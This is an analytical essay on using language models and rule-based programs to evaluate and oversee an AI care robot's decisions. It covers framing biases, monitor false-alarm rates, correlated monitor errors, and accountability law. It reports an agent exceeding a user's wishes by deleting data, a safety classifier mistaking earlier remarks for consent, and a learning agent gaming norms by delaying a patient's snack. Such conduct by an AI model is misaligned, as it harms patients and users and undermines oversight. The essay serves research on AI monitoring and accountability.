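A language model doesn't get tired, and it can examine every decision. *MoReBench* (2025) tests the quality of a model's moral reasoning on 1,000 cases, using 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Typical criteria require an answer to identify a particular consideration or to justify how it weighs two of them. In about two-fifths of the cases, an AI system has to make the decision. A model's skill at mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well it would do on the test.

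The criteria measure the quality of a model's reasoning, not the conclusion it reaches. When experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in the same cases, the two sets of arguments had similar average scores, 0.53 and 0.55. A high score therefore means that a model's reasoning covers the right considerations, but two models with high scores could still give different answers about whether to block an action.

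In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. On 100 of the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 68 and 72 out of 100 when they wrote ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar then gave the models the experts' task of listing the criteria for a good answer. The models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria and added many relevant considerations that the experts had left out. Some of the experts' criteria also broke the benchmark's requirement of generality, and rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

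This is good evidence that models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that they would make good evaluators, because four much smaller models did almost as well at the listing task (81% to 86%) while scoring only 53 to 58 on ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar themselves separate moral knowledge from the ability to organise it into a reasonable answer. An evaluator needs the second ability because it has to decide whether a confused patient's safety outweighs their privacy, not just list both.

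A model's agreement with people can mislead, because they may reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) sets out a method for comparing people's and models' verdicts separately from the moral grounds they give, such as harm, honesty or respect. For example, a nurse and a model might both object when a robot reads out a patient's results, the nurse because it is disrespectful and the model because it might cause harm. They would then disagree about a disclosure that was disrespectful but harmed nobody.

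### The same case in different words

An evaluator's verdict should not depend on how a case is described. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on a larger scale. They took 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decide who was at fault. They then changed the description or the instructions while keeping the underlying conflict the same:

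| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| A different point of view, such as third person instead of first | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |

The system prompt is the part of the input that normally holds the operator's standing instructions. The first figure means little, because the models changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts even when they received exactly the same text again. The other figures are well above the average for such repeats. Four models designed to reason at length before answering were not clearly more consistent, and changed about 19% of their verdicts.

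Most of the instability was in cases where the blame was unclear. When the researchers altered the description, only 8.9% of verdicts that the other person was at fault changed, compared with 54% of verdicts that nobody was. A model might therefore be steady about a robot that reads out private results, but its verdict on one that wakes a patient for lunch could depend on whether the planner's log is written in the first person ("I woke the patient") or the third ("the robot woke the patient").

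These models are old, and newer ones may be more stable. A hospital can easily check its own evaluator by submitting each test case several times in different words. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, which shows that the evaluator is unreliable on that kind of case even if the hospital doesn't know which verdict is wrong.

### Bias toward inaction and toward "no"

Some wording changes shift verdicts in a consistent direction. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in four studies and found that the models had a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing. Unlike people, most models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question.

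404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports on a comparison of people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. When the researchers reversed a question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, people's answers shifted by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the models' shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

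What these biases would do to an evaluator with a veto depends on the question it has to answer. Suppose the planner proposes to wake a diabetic patient who needs to eat:

| Question for the evaluator | Outcome favoured by a bias toward "no" | Outcome favoured by a bias toward inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Should the robot wake the patient? | Patient sleeps | Patient sleeps |
| Should the robot let the patient sleep? | Patient wakes | Patient sleeps |
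| Should you stop the robot from waking the patient? | Patient wakes | Patient wakes |

With the first wording, both biases favour a veto, so the evaluator would stop too many actions, including some whose omission causes harm. With the third, both favour not intervening, because the evaluator's inaction lets the robot proceed, so the evaluator would miss wrongful actions. An engineer who chose between these wordings for style would unknowingly decide how cautious the robot is.

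Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested something close to the third wording. In one of their 218 scenarios, a driver has hit a deer and a friend can end its suffering. In one version, the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend will kill it unless the driver intervenes, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times chooses inaction in each version, which leaves the deer suffering in the first and lets the friend kill it in the second.

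Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 18% of the scenarios, Grok 4.3 in 12% and GLM-4.6 in 25%. Across all 13 models, the rate ranged from 6% to 55%. The test cannot separate the two biases, because "no" always meant inaction. Lee and colleagues had also selected hard scenarios, where models playing different moral philosophers disagreed. For the five models they added later, the rate averaged 17% on these scenarios and 7.5% on a random sample of all the scenarios they had written.

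Asking the model to state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias, but some models began to choose action in both versions instead. Asking for a tentative answer first and then the case against it made the bias worse. A simpler safeguard is to ask the evaluator both questions and send the case to a person whenever the answers conflict.

The biases probably come from training. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version its developers had tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The original, untuned model did not, and neither did a version tuned on data from psychology experiments.

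### Models that judge another agent's actions

An evaluator would have to judge a stream of mostly routine actions rather than moral dilemmas on paper. The classifier in Claude Code judges such a stream. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and checked the agent's riskier actions before they took effect. A fast first stage flagged anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasoned about the flagged actions.

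The complete classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions taken during ordinary work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting something the user might have wanted to keep. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. A care robot's evaluator could make the same mistake, for example by treating a patient's permission to tell the nurse about their glucose as permission to tell a visitor.

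*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that language models misclassified between 9% and 24% of the records of agents operating phone apps. Those models judged whether the agent had completed its task, which isn't a moral question. The Claude Code classifier judges whether an action is authorised, which is a moral question but a narrow one. There is still little evidence on how well a model judges the full range of wrongs another agent might commit.

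### When wrongs are rare

Even an accurate evaluator produces mostly false alarms if wrong decisions are rare enough. Suppose 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong, and the evaluator flags 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. Out of 100,000 decisions, 100 are wrong and 99,900 are right. The evaluator flags 90 of the wrong ones and 4,995 of the right ones, so 90 of its 5,085 flags, or 1.8%, are correct.

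The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the proportion of decisions that are wrong, *s* is the share of wrong decisions the evaluator flags, and *f* is the share of right decisions it flags. If 1 decision in 10 were wrong, two-thirds of the same evaluator's flags would be correct, with *s* and *f* unchanged, because there would be many more wrong decisions to find.

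The rates that Anthropic measured show how much *f* matters. The table assumes 100,000 decisions of which 100 are wrong, which is not a figure from Anthropic:

| Evaluator | Wrong decisions flagged | Right decisions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Claude Code classifier, first stage only | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Claude Code classifier, both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% |

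The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through ten more wrong decisions. About five in six of the remaining flags are still mistaken. An evaluator that caught 90% of wrong decisions could flag no more than about 0.09% of right ones if half its flags were to be correct.

Whether it matters that few flagged decisions are wrong depends on what happens after a flag. If the evaluator in the first example has a veto, it stops about 55 good decisions for every wrong one. That may be acceptable when a wrong decision discloses someone's medical records and a mistaken veto only delays a magazine. It would be hard to justify if the vetoes also stopped lunch deliveries to people with diabetes.

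If the flags go to a nurse instead, a robot that makes 1,000 decisions a day will send about 51 flags, and on most days at most one will be correct. The nurse has far less to read than before, but after dismissing 50 false alarms may well dismiss the correct flag too. The Claude Code testers faced a similar task, with one dangerous request in a long series of harmless ones.

An evaluator is also hard to test when wrong decisions are rare. At this rate, someone would have to review about 100,000 decisions to find 100 wrong ones. Anthropic had only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly have been from about 9% to 30%. Testers can invent cases to get a larger sample, but invented cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

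### Why an evaluator may share the system's errors

Adding a second evaluator might seem an easy way to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of wrongs and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. But if both find the same cases difficult, they miss more. For two evaluators with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation ρ between their misses:

share of wrongs that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

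With *p* at 10% and a correlation of 0.25, they both miss 3.25%, more than three times as many.

Language models' errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more similar among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Choosing the most capable model as an evaluator could therefore mean fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder for another model to catch.

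The same reasoning applies when the deciding system is also a language model. If developers trained it and its evaluator on similar text and then tuned both on similar human ratings, the two are likely to share false beliefs and biases. For example, a planner tuned as a chatbot might leave the drowsy patient alone because its tuning favors inaction. An evaluator tuned the same way might approve for the same reason, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A meal scheduler and a language model have much less in common, though both can still rely on the same faulty glucose reading.

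Even copies of one model do not share every error. Grok 4.20, for example, judged most of its own violations to be wrong when it reviewed them in a separate session. An evaluator of the same kind as the system can therefore help catch wrongs that the system commits under pressure, but it is a poor safeguard against wrongs that neither recognises.

Reading the evaluators' internal states instead of their answers helps less than one might hope. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models checked claims, and both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false ones. Using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, reduced this to 9.1%. The improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, as their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers (0.28 against 0.25).

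A nurse and a language model probably make less similar errors than two language models do, at least when the nurse judges a case without seeing the model's verdict. Once the nurse sees the verdict, automation bias makes the nurse's judgment less independent. An evaluator's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will supervise a particular planner. The hospital needs to know how many of that planner's wrong decisions the evaluator misses, and measuring this requires people who can identify those decisions without relying on the planner or the evaluator.

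## Whose moral standard applies and who answers for the verdict

People often disagree about which decisions are wrong, but an evaluator still has to apply some standard.

Experts can disagree about the purpose of even a simple rule. The care robot shares a patient's data with a person who asks, unless the patient has not consented or the person is not authorised. When De Sanctis and colleagues asked four experts which moral principles their rules served, two thought this exception protected the patient's autonomy. A third argued that it stated a legal requirement. The researchers agreed with the third and stopped listing autonomy as one of the exception's purposes.

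The robot behaves the same way on either reading, but the exception's purpose matters when someone has to revise the rule. Suppose a new law lets researchers use patients' data without consent. If the exception only states the law, its writers should change it to give researchers access, but if it protects autonomy, they have a reason to keep it as it is. Experts who approve the same wording today may therefore disagree about whether to change it after such a law passes.

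### The Jiminy adviser

One response is to give the evaluator several standards and a procedure for settling conflicts between them. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose such a design in *The Jiminy Advisor*. Their advisor represents each stakeholder, meaning a person or institution with an interest in the system's behaviour, by a set of norms collected in advance. Some norms oblige or permit an action, while *constitutive norms* classify a situation, for example as an emergency.

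An *argument* is a chain of norms that leads from the facts to a conclusion. Two conflicting obligations normally defeat each other, while a permission defeats an obligation that conflicts with it. The program looks for sets of arguments that contain no conflict and can defeat every argument against them. If it finds two such sets with incompatible obligations, there is a moral dilemma.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 50 milligrams per decilitre. The patient has told the robot to keep the readings from the staff, who might cancel a weekend at home. The three stakeholders have these norms:

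| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| Patient | If I have asked for secrecy, tell nobody. |
| Law | Without consent, tell nobody. In a medical emergency, telling someone without consent is permitted. |
| Hospital | If glucose is below 70, tell the nurse. A reading below 54 counts as a medical emergency. |

Jiminy can try up to four levels of reasoning:

1. It considers each stakeholder's norms separately. The patient's and the law's require silence, while the hospital's require the robot to tell the nurse. The legal exception has no effect yet, because the law does not define an emergency.
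2. It puts the arguments together to see which ones survive. Silence and telling the nurse defeat each other, so the dilemma remains.
3. It combines the norms, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The hospital's definition of an emergency now triggers the legal permission, which defeats both arguments for silence. The robot tells the nurse.
4. If the dilemma had remained, Jiminy would have used a further set of rules about which stakeholder takes priority in which circumstances.

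A majority vote would have kept the nurse uninformed, and Liao and colleagues reject majority rule. The outcome seems right, but it depends on how the hospital defined an emergency. If the hospital had set the limit at 70 instead of 54, it would have overridden the patient's wish at every low reading. The patient could respond with a norm that a reading they can correct with a glass of juice is not an emergency. The two definitions would then conflict, and the dilemma would return.

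Combining norms can also add dilemmas without resolving any. The third level did this in the paper's main example, in which a smart speaker overhears a threat to society.

If the patient's glucose is 64, there is no emergency, and the first three levels do not resolve the dilemma. At the fourth, the robot stays silent if a rule puts the patient above the hospital, and tells the nurse if a rule puts the hospital above both the patient and the law. Liao and colleagues prevent a stakeholder from using its own disputed opinion to trigger a priority in its favour, but they assume that someone has already supplied the priority rules, which are the hardest part to agree on.

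An earlier version, *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), has the same gap. It describes a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room and must either call the police or leave the matter to the parents. The choice depends on a ranking of six values, with legality first, which the paper again takes as given. It also depends on how the program compares sets of values. One method selects calling the police, while the other accepts either outcome.

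Jiminy's main advantage is that people can trace its verdicts. The nurse could learn that the robot spoke because the hospital classed the reading as an emergency, and the patient would know which norm to contest. One objection is that people could instead resolve every conflict before the robot goes into use, since Jiminy handles only situations the stakeholders have foreseen. The short version of *The Jiminy Advisor* replies that stakeholders can change over a system's lifetime, and a separate component lets people add or remove them.

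A system that learns may also exploit the exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) builds on Jiminy to supervise learning agents and describes the risk of *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games the norms instead of respecting their purpose. For example, a care robot that earned points for answering visitors' questions might learn to delay a patient's snack until the patient's glucose level counted as an emergency, which would lift the ban on telling people about it.

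### Law, expert agreement and the user's choice

Designers could instead take the standard from a single source, such as the law, which has public authority and an established way of changing. Amitai and Oren Etzioni, who propose programs to oversee AI systems, have defended using the law. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Experts*, one of them estimates that legislation covers about 90% of the behaviour people really care about, and says that the legislature should make the ethical decisions because it reflects society's values.

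But the law doesn't settle whether a robot should encourage a tired patient, and enforcing it involves discretion even in the cases it does cover. Liao and colleagues observe that authorities don't prosecute every offence, and they ask who would buy a device that reported all its owner's offences. A machine that enforced the law to the letter could be much stricter than the society that made it.

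Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, want machines to follow principles drawn from cases on which ethicists agree, and to make no decisions where ethicists do not. They concede that some areas may lack a consensus, but think people agree more readily about how machines should treat humans than about how humans should treat one another.

One example is a car that can take control from its driver. Each action gets a score for each of five duties, including staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy and preventing harm to people. A learning program compares the scores of the better and worse action in each case and derives a general principle. When a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, the agreed answer is that the car should not intervene, so the principle has to allow some illegal driving.

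The principle that the program derived from six cases ranks one action above another if the first does better at either staying in lane or preventing harm to people, whatever happens to the other duties. This is a flaw, because if a car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, the principle ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover every interaction between duties, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

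More cases will not settle a question on which ethicists remain divided. Suppose they disagree about the patient whose glucose is 64. The robot cannot avoid the decision, because staying silent is one of the disputed options. It cannot hand the decision to the nurse either, because that would reveal the reading.

If the user chooses the moral standard, experts don't need to agree on one. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that people can adapt the rules to each user's values, and suggest a later version could let the robot and the user negotiate a duty. Letting the user choose suits decisions that mainly affect the patient, such as whether to exercise in silence.

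Letting the user decide works less well when a choice affects other people. Liao and colleagues cite research on driverless cars that would sacrifice one passenger to save several pedestrians. People like such cars when they think of themselves as pedestrians, but would rather not buy one. Similarly, a hospital patient has no right to decide whether a robot discloses a roommate's results. A patient confused by low glucose may also be unable to make a sound choice.

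The three sources can work together. The law can set limits, patients can choose within them, and cases that experts agree on can serve as tests. Someone would still need the authority to decide cases like the reading of 64, and patients should be able to find out who that is.

### What checks the evaluator

If the planner needs an evaluator because it might act wrongly, the evaluator seems to need one too, because it might judge wrongly. A second evaluator would then need a third, and so on without end.

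In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Etzioni and Etzioni propose "AI Guardians", programs that check whether an operational AI system has strayed too far from its programmers' guidelines and bring it back if it has. In *Keeping AI Legal*, they argue that auditors, inspectors and police cannot do this unaided, because AI programs make many decisions, lack transparency and may change often.

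*We need AI guardians that adhere to human law and values* (University of Washington, 2016) reports a comparison between AI guardians and the circuit breaker in a house, which is far simpler than the electrical system it protects. Likewise, a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system cannot outwit it. This weakens the regress as long as the evaluator stays simple enough to check. But a circuit breaker only has to detect whether the current is too high, and no comparable measurement shows that a disclosure is wrong.

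A formal proof that the evaluator always follows its rules can stop part of the regress, because no second program is needed to check that it does. As with Ethan, though, the rules or the facts could still be wrong.

A public audit can examine the rules themselves. In Jiminy, stakeholders can see each other's norms, so patients could object to the hospital's definition of an emergency. Caleb Watney, quoted alongside Etzioni by the Washington Free Beacon, suggests transparent, open-source software. Published rules are useful only if someone with enough time and knowledge reads them, and patients would learn very little from the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

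That leaves human institutions to answer for the verdict. Etzioni sees no easy answer to who guards the guardians, and relies on a human presence and an off-switch for both the operational program and its overseer. Switching off the robot stops it from acting, but Liao and colleagues note that switching off Jiminy, an overseer, leaves the agent's actions unconstrained. A hospital therefore has to decide who may use each switch and what happens to the patients afterwards.

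Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, focus ethical assessment on institutions, asking whether the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines is ethical. They describe three tasks for those who govern it. On the ward, patients and staff would first check that the rules serve their values. They would then check that everyone does their part, including whoever charges the smartwatches. Finally, they would revise the rules based on what happened.

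The Etzionis hold that people need programs to oversee AI, and that the programs need people to oversee them. People then have less to check, because they can examine the evaluator's rules and a sample of its verdicts instead of every decision the robot makes. This arrangement can look circular, but that would defeat it only if a check were worthless without a further guarantee. Appeal courts have no such guarantee and still correct many mistakes. Wherever the checking stops, some mistakes will remain, as they do after the last court has ruled.

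### Who is responsible for a wrong verdict

Suppose the robot refuses food to a patient with low glucose, who then collapses. Who is responsible depends on what went wrong:

| Role | What might have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Designer | The software lost the glucose reading before it reached the evaluator. |
| Operator (the hospital) | Nobody charged the patient's smartwatch. |
| Author of the rules | The rule on food had no exception for low glucose. |
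| Evaluator | A nurse saw the reading and wrongly approved the refusal. |

If the evaluator is a program, the last row has no equivalent. A program that correctly applies a bad rule is doing what its makers intended, and if it misapplies a good rule, somebody built in the fault or failed to find it. The people in the other three roles are therefore responsible in both cases.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour. People are responsible only if they can know enough about the machine and control it. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to predict what it will do, so blaming them would be unfair, and the machine cannot take the blame either. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime.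 Its programmers could not foresee its choices, its commander did not determine them, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths.

The meal planner hardly raises this problem, since it does not learn and anyone who can see its timetable can predict its refusals. Suppose the hospital replaces it with a planner that learns. An evaluator that reliably blocks disclosures made without consent would give the hospital control over that kind of wrong, even though nobody can predict what the planner will propose. The hospital could no longer excuse such a disclosure on the grounds that the planner is unpredictable. If the hospital knew about the evaluator and chose not to install it, it could be responsible for that choice.

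An evaluator can also make responsibility harder to assign. The planner's makers may test it less carefully because they expect the evaluator to catch mistakes, while the evaluator's makers may assume the planner is mostly sound. If the evaluator is itself a learning system, the hospital has two components whose errors it cannot predict.

Putting a nurse in that role creates a different danger. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame can fall on the person nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. A nurse with ten seconds to approve each decision would be easy to blame for the patient's collapse. The hospital that set the pace would be more at fault, even though blaming the nurse would appear to fill the gap.

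An evaluator with readable rules and real power therefore narrows the gap in the situations its rules cover, especially if the hospital has agreed in advance who is responsible for each part. The gap widens when the evaluator is a learned system with no clear owner or a nurse with no time to judge.

Chopra and Singh offer a partial answer for cases in which nobody is to blame. They define accountability as a relationship in which one party can call on another to explain what happened. In their example, an algorithm rejects creditworthy black applicants for mortgages although it uses no information about race. A regulator calls the finance company to account and finds that it broke no rule, was not negligent and could not have known, so the company is accountable but not blameworthy. Similarly, the hospital could owe a patient an explanation and a change to the rules even if it did nothing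 wrong. This would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to be responsible for a wrongful death, but it would keep the hospital from using the robot as an excuse not to explain what happened.

### Liability when a machine makes ethical decisions

Tort law, which governs compensation for harm, has a similar difficulty. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argued in 2018 that it copes well with a machine that keeps to known constraints. If a toaster electrocutes someone, it has malfunctioned, and the injured person can rely on the rules for defective products. They think the same rules can apply, at least in principle, to a machine whose designers have imposed ethical constraints on it, such as a vehicle paired with Arkin's governor.

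They consider tort law inadequate when designers leave the ethical decision to the machine. Important norms are often vague, so the machine has to interpret them, and a harmful interpretation does not prove that the product is defective. A court would have to ask something closer to whether the machine had taken due care. If a separate company supplied the ethical reasoning component, that company might bear the blame instead of the manufacturer.

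On this view, a rule-based evaluator fits existing law better than a language model that weighs privacy against safety itself. But the division isn't always clear. If a robot perfectly applies a bad hospital definition of an emergency, it has not malfunctioned, and a court would have to decide whether the design was defective. That could require the moral judgement that the fixed rule seemed to avoid.

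The law could make someone pay whether or not the machine was defective. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept that this might work legally, but they fear it would discourage companies from developing ethical machines and reduce the pressure to find out what went wrong.

European law has since changed. A 2024 directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, and they can presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. This should help the patient who collapsed. A patient whose results the robot read out to a visitor would have to rely on data protection law instead, because a breach of privacy alone does not create liability under the directive.

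### The ethical black box

Deciding which person or company is responsible requires evidence of how the robot reached its decision. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed the ethical black box by analogy with an aircraft's flight recorder. For the care robot, each entry could contain:

- the time, the sensor readings and the conditions that the software derived from them;
- the planner's proposal;
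- the rules that applied, the evaluator's verdict and any human intervention;
- what the robot actually did;
- the versions of the rules and thresholds in force.

Suppose the patient who collapsed had a glucose reading of 64. If the box contains no reading, investigators can look for a flat battery or a lost message. If it shows the reading followed by "glucose not low", they can look up the threshold and find out who set it. If it shows that the evaluator ordered a snack and the robot never delivered one, the fault occurred after the evaluator's decision.

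A black box can record only the data it receives, so it cannot show that a patient looked pale if the robot could not detect it. It also holds a detailed history of patients' health, so the hospital has to protect it from the kind of disclosure the evaluator is meant to prevent.

Chopra and Singh add that being able to trace an action is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A patient can hold the hospital accountable for a loss of privacy even if nobody can identify the attacker who caused it. A person who gets someone else to break a rule remains accountable, even though the record shows only the other person's action.

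### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties of oversight and record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. A care robot could fall into this class if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment. For such a system:

- The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.
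- The organisation that uses it must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- The system must record events automatically, and both the provider and the user must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

These duties were to start in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. They do not yet apply to the care robot under either timetable.

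The duties overlap with ethical evaluation but do not require it. The overseer must be a person, so a software evaluator would not be enough. The oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which covers a disclosure without consent but probably not a lack of tact with a tired patient. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but unlike an ethical black box, they need not record the moral reason for each decision.

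Data protection law comes closer to requiring reasons. As Liao and colleagues point out, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people affected by automated decision-making a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. An evaluator that can trace its verdict to a stated norm would make this information easier to provide.

The AI Act may not apply to the simplest version of the robot. According to its preamble, its definition of AI should not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it might exclude both a planner that follows a timetable and an evaluator with nine hand-written rules. The hospital would then have no duty under the Act to keep a log or appoint an overseer, although the rules on medical devices and patient data could still apply.
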